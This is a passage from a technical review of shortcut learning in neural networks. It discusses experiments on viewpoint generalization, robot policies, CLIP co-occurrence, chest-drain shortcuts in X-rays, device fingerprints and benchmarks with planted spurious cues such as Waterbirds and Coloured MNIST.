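Viewpoints give an experimenter more control than subclasses, because the object itself stays the same. Suppose that a network has seen a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*, asked whether it could recognise a Thunderbird from the side. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks.)

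They rendered realistic street scenes with five car models, each seen from five ranges of angles, which makes 25 combinations. They held out five combinations for testing, with each model and each range appearing once. They built training sets from increasing numbers of the other 20 combinations but kept every set at 3,400 images, so a set with 10 combinations had 340 images of each and a set with 20 had 170. The networks had to identify both the car model and the viewpoint. They repeated the procedure with photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, using six categories, six viewpoints and 70,000 training images.

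As the number of combinations in the training set grew, accuracy on unseen combinations rose and accuracy on familiar ones fell. Madan and colleagues plot the accuracies without listing the values, and describe the changes as a "significant improvement" and "some drop". They attribute the drop to the greater variety of images within each category and viewpoint, which makes the task harder. An engineer who tested only on familiar combinations would therefore choose the less varied training set, even though it would make the network worse at recognising a Thunderbird from a new side.

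With more combinations, the training data show each car from more sides, so the unseen view may be less unfamiliar to the network. At the same time, viewpoint becomes a weaker cue to the car's model, just as shape became a weaker cue to colour in the larger grids of the previous section.

Madan and colleagues ran a control experiment to test the simplest version of the first explanation, that accuracy rises because the training viewpoints are closer to the unseen ones. They started with the closest viewpoints and then added more distant ones, which made the training images less like the test images on average. Accuracy on the unseen combinations still rose, so closer viewpoints cannot account for the gain. The experiment leaves open whether the networks learned better features or the viewpoint merely became less useful as a shortcut.

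Network design also mattered. Two separate networks, one to identify the car model and one to identify the viewpoint, did much better on unseen combinations than a single network with shared layers. On familiar combinations, the shared network did as well or slightly better. Separate networks with an eighth as many neurons still beat a widened shared network, so size does not explain the difference.

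Madan and colleagues explain this through individual neurons, the units that make up each layer. To recognise a Thunderbird from any side, a network needs neurons that respond strongly to Thunderbirds and weakly to other cars (selectivity), and that respond about equally from every viewpoint (invariance). For a neuron that prefers one car model, the two scores are

$$S = \frac{\hat{a} - \bar{a}}{\hat{a} + \bar{a}}, \qquad I = 1 - (a_{\max} - a_{\min}).$$

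Here $\hat{a}$ is the neuron's average activity for its preferred model and $\bar{a}$ is its average for other models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other two terms are its highest and lowest activity for the preferred model across viewpoints. The specialization score is $\sqrt{S \cdot I}$. A neuron that averages 0.8 for Thunderbirds, ranging from 0.6 to 1.0, and 0.2 for other cars has $S = 0.6$ and $I = 0.6$, so its specialization is also 0.6. A neuron that responds only to Thunderbirds seen from the front has an invariance of 0, so its specialization is also 0.

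Specialization rose with the number of combinations and was higher in the separate networks, and accuracy on unseen combinations followed the same pattern. A shared network has to keep information about viewpoint, even though discarding it would help with the car-model task. The evidence is correlational, as Madan and colleagues acknowledge, and other mechanisms could produce the same accuracy.

### Objects seen from only a few sides

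People see some objects from all sides and others from only a few. To reproduce this, Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, trained networks to identify which of 50 3D models of one type of object, such as airplanes, an image showed. In training, between 10 and 40 of the objects appeared at every orientation, and the rest at only a narrow range, for example with the nose pointing down. The total number of images was always 200,000.

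Accuracy on the partially seen objects at new orientations rose with the number of fully seen objects, but only for some orientations. The networks generalized mainly to in-plane rotations, which turn the image without revealing any new surface of the object. They also generalized to small turns away from the familiar orientations and to views with a similar silhouette, such as an airplane from behind when training had shown it from the front. Adding fully seen objects improved accuracy mostly on the in-plane rotations. At the remaining orientations, accuracy was no better than guessing.

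Cooper and colleagues combined these three rules into a formula whose output correlated above 0.8 with measured accuracy in every condition. They chose the formula's parameters to maximize that correlation, so it measures how well the rules describe the pattern, a weaker result than predicting it in advance.

They propose that invariance spreads through shared features. For example, a neuron that detects a type of engine learns to respond to it from many sides because the training images of fully seen airplanes show it that way. If a partially seen airplane has a similar engine, the same neuron responds to that engine even at orientations missing from that airplane's training images. Two findings support this: neurons that were more invariant for fully seen objects were also more invariant for partially seen ones, and greater invariance was associated with higher accuracy. Some transfer even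 occurred between airplanes and abstract figures made of blocks.

The mechanism does not explain why the networks fail at the other orientations. They recognised fully seen objects almost perfectly at every orientation, so the images contained enough information. Cooper and colleagues suspect that rotations in depth are harder to handle because parts of the object hide others.

A shortcut could also contribute. Outside the narrow range, every training image shows one of the fully seen objects, so an unusual orientation is evidence against all the partially seen ones. This resembles partial exposure, where circles appeared with only one label. A network that used this cue would tend to name a fully seen object whenever the orientation was unusual, so it would do worse than chance on partially seen objects at those orientations. Accuracy at the difficult orientations was at or below chance,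 which is consistent with this shortcut but doesn't establish it. Counting how often the wrong answers named fully seen objects would test whether the network used it.

### Robots trained on separate collections

Engineers often train robot controllers, known as policies, on Open X-Embodiment, which pools more than a million recorded episodes from many independently collected sub-datasets. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 27 of these sub-datasets. Each covers a narrow range of scenes and tasks, and only 165 of the 182,158 tasks occur in more than one sub-dataset.

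A policy can therefore identify the sub-dataset from the background or the camera angle, and the sub-dataset narrows down the task. In a simulated environment, three policies instructed to put a spoon on a towel all consistently picked up a can of coke instead, a task from a different sub-dataset.

Xing and colleagues calculated how strong this link is for two sub-datasets of equal size that have nothing in common. Let $u$ stand for what matters to the task, such as the instruction, and $v$ for what does not, such as the viewpoint. Within each sub-dataset, $u$ and $v$ vary independently. The normalized mutual information between them, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other, is

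$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C + 4}.$$

$C$ measures the total variety within the two sub-datasets as the sum of the entropies of $u$ and $v$ in each. Entropy is 0 bits for a property with a single value and 2 bits for one with four equally common values. With one task and one viewpoint per sub-dataset, $C = 0$ and $\bar{I} = 1$, so the viewpoint determines the task. With four tasks and four viewpoints in each, $C = 8$ and $\bar{I} = 1/3$. In this second case, the viewpoint still identifies the sub-dataset with certainty, but four tasks remain possible. The sub-datasets have to overlap to keep the viewpoint from identifying which one an example belongs to.

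Xing and colleagues tested this with a real robot arm. They took $\pi_0$, a policy already trained on large collections of robot data, and gave it 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all filmed by the left camera, and 20 with a snack bag, all filmed by the right camera. Both bags were on the table every time. They then swapped the cameras. People watched the recordings and gave each attempt a shortcut score of 1 if the robot went for the object paired with that viewpoint in the demonstrations, 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, even clumsily, and 0.5 if its behaviour was unclear.

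| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object, filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With artificial views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

The test paired the two familiar objects with the two familiar viewpoints in new combinations. With only ten trials per condition, the percentages are imprecise, but the scoring distinguishes the shortcut from other failures. When the training data included the third object, the score was 0, so the 25% of attempts that failed did so for reasons other than the shortcut. In related simulations, as the training data became more varied, policies stopped following the viewpoint before they began to succeed at the task. The success rate alone would not have shown that earlier change.

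The third object helped even though it added no pictures of the two missing pairings. It appeared with both cameras, so it did not create a new link between a cue and an answer, as the additional group in partial exposure did. But when Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints in simulation from 2 to 10 and gave each task its own viewpoint, one policy's success on swapped pairings fell to zero. Gerigk and colleagues likewise note that more data reduces the problem only when it introduces the relevant variation.

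An ordinary test may not expose these shortcuts. *LangForce* (2026) trained a robot model without instructions, and it still succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that received them. The scene almost always revealed the task, so a model could do well on the test without using language. This does not prove that the model with instructions ignored them.

### Concepts that seldom appear together

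Very large datasets contain most combinations of common things, but some combinations are much rarer than others. CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, learns to convert each image and caption into a list of numbers so that matching pairs get similar lists. To classify a picture, it compares the picture's list with those of captions such as "a photo of a broom" and picks the caption with the closest list. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) studies versions of CLIP trained on 400 million such pairs from the web.

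They measured how often two words occurred in the same caption, relative to what chance would produce:

$$\text{PMI}(c_1, c_2) = \log \frac{p(c_1, c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}$$

This quantity, pointwise mutual information (PMI), distinguishes words that rarely occur together from words that are rare themselves. If one word appears in 1% of captions and another in 0.1%, they would appear together in 0.001% of captions by chance. If they occur together in 0.01%, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is positive, whereas the PMI is negative if they occur together less often than chance predicts.

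Qu and Xie then used an image generator to make 200,000 images, each containing an ImageNet object and a second concept, and tested whether CLIP could identify the object. The correlation between accuracy and PMI was 0.97, which must be based on averages over many images, since CLIP's answer for any single image is either right or wrong. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher on the 5% of images with the highest PMI than on the 5% with the lowest. Using larger models narrowed this gap only slightly, from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

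Generated images cannot show whether a shortcut is the reason accuracy varies with PMI, because the generator also learned from existing images and may draw a broom less convincingly in an unusual scene. Qu and Xie therefore took real ImageNet photographs and pasted a small picture of a second object into each, at most a tenth of the size of the original. The main object looked the same except where the pasted picture covered it, but accuracy still varied with PMI, with a correlation of 0.75 and a gap of 10 points.

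This is good evidence that CLIP uses accompanying objects as a cue, because an unfamiliar-looking main object cannot explain the gap. It is less direct than the evidence from the robot experiment, which also recorded whether the wrong action was the one the shortcut would produce. The pasted objects may also differ in other ways, such as how distracting they are.

Systems that use CLIP to process images show a similar pattern. LLaVA, which combines CLIP with a language model to answer questions about pictures, had a 15-point gap on open-ended questions. On yes-or-no questions whose correct answer was "yes", it was right more often when the concepts in the question commonly occurred together. Qu and Xie interpret this as a bias towards "yes" whatever the picture shows, but questions whose correct answer is "no" would test this better, because the bias would cause errors on them.

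Further training on photographs with pasted objects reduced the gap on new photographs of that kind from 10 points to 1. On the generated scenes, the link between PMI and accuracy was almost the same as after training on unedited photographs.

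## Classes and subclasses that carry a distinctive mark

A training set can include every subclass and still lead a classifier to learn a shortcut if most members of one class carry a mark that other classes lack. The best-known example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that shows up on X-rays taken afterwards, so a network trained to detect pneumothorax can do well by detecting the tube instead.

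### Chest drains

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 conditions. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain. The radiologist then labelled the test images by hand and found a drain in 80% of the pneumothorax cases.

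| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | not given |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the network scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The positive predictive value is the share of the network's positive answers that are correct.

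The AUC figures don't quite fit with 80% of cases having drains. If both subclasses are compared with the same healthy X-rays, the overall AUC is the average of the subclass AUCs weighted by their shares of cases, which would be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91. An overall AUC of 0.87 would require drains in about 59% of cases. The comparisons may have used different healthy X-rays, but the gap between the subclasses is large either way.

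Untreated pneumothorax matters most here because it can be fatal, while treated cases are usually harmless. A patient with a drain has also already been diagnosed, so a detector adds little. A hospital or regulator that saw only the overall score of 0.87 would not have known that this network did worst on the patients who needed it.

Still, the gap alone does not prove that the network used the drain, because doctors may leave small pneumothoraces untreated, and small ones are harder to see. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) describes a balanced set of 4,758 X-rays in which 74% of the pneumothorax cases had a chest tube, compared with 11% of the others. Predicting pneumothorax from the tube alone would be right 81% of the time. Tubes were slightly more common in the quarter of cases with the smallest pneumothoraces (77%) than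 in the quarter with the largest (71%), so size can't explain the link in this collection.

They then compared the performance of large pretrained networks on cases with and without a tube, using only the smallest quarter. They concluded that the networks used the tube as a shortcut for classification, but that it did not help with the harder task of outlining the pneumothorax. This comparison is a better test for a shortcut than the original gap because all these cases were small.

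Newer kinds of model also show the effect, though its size varies. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested six CLIP-based medical models, and all six did better on X-rays with drains than on those without. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller gap for one such model on CXR14, where its AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

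This is weak evidence of progress for two reasons. First, the first figure may compare pneumothorax cases with other X-rays that also show drains, as subgroup figures often do. If so, the drain cannot help the model within that group, and the gap would be small even for a model that relied on drains. Second, the drain labels are doubtful. For X-rays without pneumothorax, they came from another network, which labeled 46% of the test images as containing drains, far above the 11% in Li and colleagues' set. Yet when Pedersen and colleagues examined five images, three labeled "no drain" contained one.

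The chest drain has since become a standard test case for methods that remove shortcuts. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), for example, uses training sets built so that 75% of cases with pneumothorax have a drain and 75% of cases without pneumothorax do not.

### Hidden stratification

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification. A labelled class contains unlabelled subsets that affect the model's training, its performance or patient outcomes. Unlike in the BREEDS tests, where the new subclasses were absent from training, the training data here may contain plenty of examples of each subclass, but the label "pneumothorax" does not distinguish them. Without subclass labels, nobody can calculate worst-group accuracy.

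A spurious mark is only one reason a classifier can do badly on a subclass. The subclass may also be rare, its visual signs may be subtle or its labels may be unreliable. For instance, a network for detecting hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of all fractures. It found only 90.0% of subtle fractures and 91.1% of those in the neck of the thigh bone, a rarer location, but a shortcut isn't needed to explain these lower rates.

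A network can also perform well on a rare subclass. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", 11% of the cases contained metal hardware such as implants, and the network detected these almost perfectly (AUC 0.98). Degenerative joint disease was about four times as common, but its AUC was only 0.76. Its signs are subtle, and only 60% of such cases were originally labelled abnormal. Metal hardware is as conspicuous as a chest drain, but it is a core feature here because a joint with an implant counts as abnormal, whereas a drain is not part of the definition of pneumothorax.

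The problem also occurs in cancer pathology. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in that field, lists hidden stratification as a recurring failure, in which models miss rare or aggressive variants despite excellent overall scores. It recommends that developers report results separately by tumour grade, stage, treatment status and scanner. Separate reporting only works for subsets someone has thought of. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find subsets automatically by clustering the network's internal features, which partly separated the cases with drains from those without.

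### Marks that arise by chance

Drains accompany pneumothorax because they are used to treat it. In a small class, a mark can also arise by chance, which Hackstein and Bender (2025) explain with a simple calculation in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*.

Suppose that images have 1,000 yes-or-no properties that are unrelated to the class. Each is true of half of all images, independently of the others. The training set has five positive examples, meaning members of the class that the network must detect. Take any one property. The first positive has some value, and each of the other four has the same value with probability 1/2. The property is therefore constant across all five with probability $2^{-4}$, or one in 16. For $n$ positives the probability is

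$$2^{1-n},$$

so about 62 of the 1,000 properties are constant across five positives. Each of these looks like a defining feature of the class.

Negative examples, which do not belong to the class, can expose such a coincidence. To separate the classes perfectly, the property must take the opposite value in every one of $m$ negatives, which multiplies the probability by $2^{-m}$. The expected number of irrelevant properties that fit the labels perfectly is then $1000 \times 2^{1-n-m}$:

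| Positives | Negatives | Irrelevant properties that fit perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 62.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.95 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.06 |

A classifier may also learn a property that doesn't fit every example. With five positives and five negatives, about 20 more of the 1,000 properties would classify nine of the ten examples correctly. Real images have far more than 1,000 properties, but many are related, so these figures show the trend, not the number of chance marks in any actual dataset.

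The formula depends only on the total $n + m$, so it implies that an extra negative is exactly as useful as an extra positive. Hackstein and Bender give two reasons why this fails in practice. First, a severe imbalance disrupts training and makes the network learn features mostly for the larger class. Second, a mark such as a copyright tag may be rare among negatives. If 1% of negatives carry the tag, there is about a 90% chance that ten of them will all lack it and so provide no evidence against the shortcut. Five positives would almost never all have such a tag by coincidence, but they easily could if they came from the same website.

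Their experiments fit this account. The researchers trained networks on three datasets, in which the small class was smiling faces, male faces or tumour tissue, and balanced the classes in each training batch. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of positives found with the share of positive predictions that are correct.

| Training examples | Smiling | Male | Tumour tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
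| 100 positives, 3,000 negatives | 81.3% | 82.2% | 86.8% |
| 200 positives, 2,000 negatives | 85.0% | 88.4% | 92.7% |

On every dataset, adding a hundred positives helped more than adding a thousand negatives. The network also learns more about what the class looks like from extra positives, so this result doesn't show that chance marks were responsible.

In a separate test they controlled the mark directly, using tissue images from different hospitals and having one hospital supply 90% of the positives but only 10% of the negatives. With 100 positives, accuracy averaged over the four groups was lowest with 100 negatives, rose as they added more, then fell again at 30 negatives per positive. They had fixed the link between hospital and label, so it did not weaken as the negatives increased. The early improvement must therefore have come from better features for recognising the tissue itself.

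### Rare classes in large collections

Most large image collections have a long tail, with a few common classes and many rare ones. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, argue that rare classes are at a disadvantage both because they have few examples and because those examples tend to share a setting. In their illustration, a network identifies a tench, a common class, by the fish itself, but identifies a speedboat, a rare class, largely by the sea around it.

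To check this more widely, they trained one network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 equally large classes, and another on a version in which some classes were rare. For each test image, they computed a class activation map, which marks the regions that contributed most to the score for the correct class, from each network. The two maps were very similar for common classes and differed more the rarer a class was in the second training set.

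For images of rare classes, they also computed a map for whichever common class the second network scored highest. This map resembled the first network's map more closely than the map for the correct class did. So the second network could often locate a rare object when scoring it as a common class, but focused on other parts of the image when scoring it as its correct class. This suggests that the network had useful features but had not connected the rare class to them.

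The evidence is indirect because a map shows which part of the input a network relied on but not what it detected there, and the network trained on equal classes may use shortcuts too. Wan and colleagues accept that similarity to that network's maps is only a proxy. A network that has seen too few examples to learn a class well could also produce a scattered map without using any particular shortcut.

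### A mark shared by several classes

A mark can mislead a network even if it does not identify a single class. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, showed this with a design called imbalanced label coupling. It joins images from two collections and lets each class from one collection appear with only some classes from the other. The main experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which has small colour photographs in ten classes. Each input contained a digit and a photograph, and the label was always the class of the photograph. The training set contained these pairs:

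| | Automobile | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Digit 2 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The photograph alone is enough to determine the label, while the digit only narrows it to two of the four. Du trained an 18-layer residual network on these images and tested it on all eight combinations, with 1,000 images of each.

The network behaved like a decision tree that checks the digit first. It labelled 99.73% of the images with the digit 1 as automobile or cat, whatever the photograph showed, then used the photograph to choose between the two. Among the images with a 1, it labelled 99.00% of the dogs as cats and most of the trucks as automobiles.

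Its overall accuracy was 49.24%. Half of the test combinations were familiar, so a perfect follower of the tree would get 50%. On the broader question of whether the photograph showed a vehicle or an animal, the network was right 96.83% of the time. So it had not ignored the photographs. It had learned from them only what the digit left undecided. Once the digit is known, telling a vehicle from an animal is enough to get every training label right, and nothing in the training loss rewards learning how cats differ from dogs. The same network trained on the photographs alone reached 87.75%. (Retraining the last layer of the misled network on all the combinations recovered only part of the difference.)

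Both senses of "partial" apply here. The training set covers only four of the eight combinations, so the network learns only some of the features in the photographs.

Du found similar behaviour with other marks. In one experiment, the digits 0 to 4 had inverted colours during training and 5 to 9 did not. At test time, the network classified digits on a white background as 0 to 4 and digits on a black background as 5 to 9. Within each group, it mostly chose the digit with the most similar shape, so a 4 on a black background became a 9 and a 3 became a 5. Another training set combined three cues (a white patch in one corner, a digit and a photograph), and the network relied on them in that order.

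These links between mark and class were perfect, and Du notes that such a clean hierarchy may be hard to observe in practice. In a less tidy experiment, closer to real data, four kinds of image damage (noise, blur, fog and added brightness) each affected two classes of CIFAR-10, and two classes stayed clean. Most kinds of damage made the network more likely to choose the two classes that had that damage in training, but the tree was much harder to see.

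### Traces of the recording device

Cameras, scanners and image software leave marks of this kind, often too faint for people to see. Stojnić and colleagues paired the 1,000 ImageNet classes with 22 JPEG compression settings. About 45 classes shared each setting, which makes the experiment a large imbalanced label coupling. As the pairing became more consistent, accuracy fell on ordinary test images but rose on test images compressed in the same way as the training images. An in-distribution test would therefore have given the highest score to the network that relied most on the compression marks.

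They also tested how easily the compression setting could be read from different layers. In a network trained on the original ImageNet, it was easy to read from the early layers and harder to read from the deeper ones. In a network trained on images whose compression settings were strongly paired with their classes, it became steadily easier to read in deeper layers. That network also became more sensitive to resizing and to the make of camera, neither of which they had paired with the classes.

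In unaltered ImageNet, though, the link between class and compression is weak, with a Cramér's V (a measure of association between categories, from 0 to 1) of 0.047. The experiment found no noticeable loss of accuracy at low values, including 0.1, so compression alone probably reduces an ordinary ImageNet classifier's accuracy very little.

Even so, widely used networks carry such traces. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) examined 47 pretrained networks by training a simple classifier on their fixed internal features. With some networks' features, the classifier could distinguish six levels of JPEG compression with more than 80% accuracy. The study also tested whether the classifier could identify the make of camera. People may photograph birds and kitchens with different equipment, so to prevent guesses based on the subject, the study covered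 the middle 95% of each picture and used different photographers for training and testing. With nine makes, chance accuracy was 11%. The classifier exceeded 20% with the features of every CLIP-type network, and 30% with some of them.

A recognisable trace is harmless unless it correlates with a label, as it did for the pneumonia detector that learned to identify the hospital. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of such a correlation in photoacoustic imaging, which sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting ultrasound. Their images came from 295 people, about half of whom had peripheral artery disease, which restricts blood flow to the legs. The images were taken with two devices of the same model, but broken sensors and electrical noise gave each device its own pattern.

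A network could still tell the two devices apart perfectly (AUC 1.0) after a five-step correction had removed most of the visible differences. Its AUC was 0.98 even with patches of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image. Detecting the disease was much harder, with an AUC of about 0.77.

Bender and colleagues then chose training sets with different correlations between device and disease. With no correlation, the disease classifier did about equally well on both devices, although its early layers still contained information about the device. With a perfect correlation, it classified everyone measured on one device as ill and everyone measured on the other as healthy. The bias was already evident at a correlation of 0.25. If there are as many ill as healthy people and both devices are used equally often, this means that 62.5% of the ill and 37.5% of the healthy were measured on the same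 device. A small study could have such an imbalance by chance.

They attribute this sensitivity to the device being so much easier to recognise than the disease. However, their two devices were different versions of the same model, which may explain part of the difference between them.

A rare disease can also coincide with a trace left by the imaging device. PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays, contains images from two makers' scanners. In the training set that Pedersen and colleagues used, each maker accounts for about half of the 69,122 images, but 219 of the 248 pneumothorax cases come from one of them. The researchers found signs that their model became confident in its early layers. An earlier study with artificial marks had found that networks pick up noise spread across the image in those layers. But the other maker's X-rays also have a letter "R" in the corner, so the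 researchers could not tell whether the model was using the scanner's noise or the letter. The results for that maker are also very uncertain because the test set includes only four of its pneumothorax cases.

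## Benchmarks with a planted shortcut

Several marks can occur together in real data, as they did in PadChest, so researchers often plant the shortcut themselves. They choose the cue, decide how often it matches the label, and test the network on images where the cue and label disagree. Unlike BREEDS, which leaves out whole subclasses, these datasets add a known cue.

### Building one

To build a benchmark with a planted shortcut, researchers choose a label and a cue that does not define it, such as the kind of animal and the background. They then decide how strongly to link the two, which papers usually report as the share of training images whose cue matches their label. To reach that share, they adjust the number of images for each combination of label and cue, either by editing images or by leaving out real ones that do not fit.

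The test set removes or reverses the link between the cue and the label. In a balanced test with two classes, the cue matches the label half the time, so a network that uses only the cue gets 50% accuracy. In a reversed test, the cue always points to the wrong label, so the same network gets 0%.

Suppose that a training set has 10,000 images, half of cats and half of dogs, and that 95% of each class has its usual background:

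| | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4,750 | 250 |
| Dog | 250 | 4,750 |

Papers often call it a 95% correlation when the background matches the label in 95% of images, although the correlation coefficient is 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.90. The set contains 500 counterexamples, 250 in each class. A rule based on the background misclassifies all of them, so a rule based on the animal's shape, which classifies them correctly, has a lower training loss. An engineer who knows the backgrounds can also count each counterexample 19 times. Since 19 × 250 = 4,750, all four combinations of animal and background then carry the same weight, and the background no longer predicts the label.

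At 100%, each class has 5,000 images on its usual background and none on the other, which leaves the same two empty cells as in the original cat and dog table. Weighting cannot help because there are no counterexamples to weight. Adding more images of the same kind cannot help either, whereas making the 95% set ten times as large would give it 5,000 counterexamples.

If the shortcut holds for 95% of the training examples, a benchmark tests whether a training method gets the network to learn from the few counterexamples instead of memorising them. There are no counterexamples if the shortcut holds for every example, so the outcome then depends on the network's design and earlier training, as it did for the robot controllers.

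### Waterbirds and CelebA

For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues took a standard collection of bird photographs, cut out each bird along its outline and pasted it onto a new background. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans or lakes and the land backgrounds show forests. Of the 4,795 training images, 95% have the matching background. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, give the size of each group:

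| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

In the test set, half the birds of each kind appear on land and half on water. Sagawa and colleagues could arrange this because they controlled the backgrounds, and the even split provides enough waterbirds on land to measure accuracy reliably. They weighted average accuracy by the group proportions in the training set. With ordinary training, average accuracy was 97.3% and accuracy in the worst group was 60.0%.

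Nobody planted the cue in CelebA. Researchers picked a label, blond hair, and a property that already went with it, gender:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 |
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 |

In CelebA, gender is a useful guide to hair colour only for men, 98% of whom are not blond. The blond class resembles the classes in Waterbirds, since only 6% of blond people are men, but about half of the people who are not blond are women. A rule that called every woman blond and every man not blond would therefore be right on just 55% of the 162,770 training images, whereas answering "not blond" every time would be right on 85%.

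The correlation coefficient between label and cue is 0.87 in the Waterbirds training set and 0.31 in CelebA. Yet models trained in the ordinary way had lower worst-group accuracy on CelebA, at 41.1%. The tasks differ in other ways too, but the CelebA result shows that accuracy on a rare group can be low even when the overall correlation is weak.

### Coloured digits

Coloured MNIST adds colour to the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) describes a version in which a network must separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. In the training set, 95% of the low digits and 5% of the high ones are red, and the rest are blue. In the test set, colour is unrelated to the label.

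Garg and colleagues report results for a harder version under the same name. It has five classes, each a pair of digits such as 0 and 1, and each class has its own colour. Only 270 of the 54,000 training images have another class's colour, about 13 for each of the 20 mismatched combinations of class and colour. Ordinary training got 0% accuracy in the worst group and 20.1% on average. The network had apparently learned almost nothing but colour, which matches the class in one of every five test images and so would give 20% accuracy on its own.

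Rarity alone does not explain the failure. The same comparison includes a digit set with no added colour, where the task is again to classify digits as low or high. Only 234 of its 43,542 training images show an 8, the same share (0.5%) as the counterexamples in the coloured set, yet ordinary training still reached 93.9% accuracy in the worst group. The rare 8s lack the planted cue that points to the wrong answer in every coloured counterexample. The comparison is imperfect because the 8s form a single group, while the coloured counterexamples form 20.

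### Two cues, or six properties

UrbanCars plants two shortcuts, the background and a second object beside the car. Its 8,000 training images are split evenly between city cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, and country cars, such as pickups and vans. The background is either city or country, and the second object is something like a fire hydrant or a cow. If the background and the object each match the car's label in 95% of images, independently of each other, neither matches the label in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the images, or 20 out of 8,000.

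An ordinarily trained network reached 97.6% accuracy on data with the same mix as the training set. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was wrong and by 11.2 points when only the object was wrong. When both were wrong, it fell by 69.2 points, far more than the two separate drops combined. With one cue wrong, the network could presumably still use the other, so a test with a single wrong cue would have made it look fairly robust. Researchers can also use the two cues to check whether a method that suppresses one shortcut makes the network rely more on the other.

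Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues (2021), in *DiagViB-6*, go further and generate every image from six independent properties: position, hue, lightness, size, shape and texture. The shapes are handwritten digits. For each experiment they choose one property as the label and link another to it, with three values of each, which makes nine combinations. One of their training sets shows these five:

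| | Blue | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 2 | shown | – | – |
| Shape 4 | – | shown | shown |
| Shape 3 | – | shown | shown |

In the training data, every 2 is blue and no other digit is, so the network can recognise a 2 by its colour. The 3s and 4s both appear in red and green, so the network also has to learn something about shape to tell them apart. The test uses the four combinations missing from the training data, such as a red 2 or a blue 3.

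Other training sets range from all nine combinations, which leaves no shortcut, to only three, where each shape has its own colour. Every training set has 43,740 images. Eulig and colleagues weaken the perfect link either by adding a few images of the missing combinations, as in the 95% set of cats and dogs, or by including some of the missing combinations in full and leaving out the rest. Common image networks made use of the rare counterexamples but benefited only to a limited extent from the combinations added in full.

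The test with rare counterexamples is easier, though, because the network has already seen some images of the combinations it is tested on. In the other design, those combinations are new. Eulig and colleagues also accept that good results on their images would not be enough to show that a network generalizes on real ones.

### A shortcut in restaurant reviews

Some text datasets already contain a strong cue. In MultiNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the sentences often used negation words such as "never" for contradictions. Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples pair a negation word with the label "follows". Sagawa and colleagues measured 82.5% accuracy on average and 65.7% in the worst group.

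Filtering can also create a cue in text data. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) filters CEBaB, a public collection of restaurant reviews. The training set contains 4,038 reviews, made up of positive reviews that mention ambiance and negative reviews that do not. The test set contains the 4,279 reviews that break this pattern. A classifier that relies only on whether a review mentions ambiance can therefore label every training example correctly but will then get every test example wrong. Since the two sets are almost equal in size, mentioning ambiance was probably only weakly correlated with sentiment before the filtering.

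Africa and Mani trained language models on half of the filtered reviews. On the test reviews, the models' answers followed the ambiance cue 40.3% of the time on average. A model that used only ambiance would have followed it every time, so these models must have used other information too, presumably what they had learned about sentiment from earlier text. Their true reliance on ambiance may even be lower than 40.3%, because on a reversed test an ordinary mistake also counts as following the cue.

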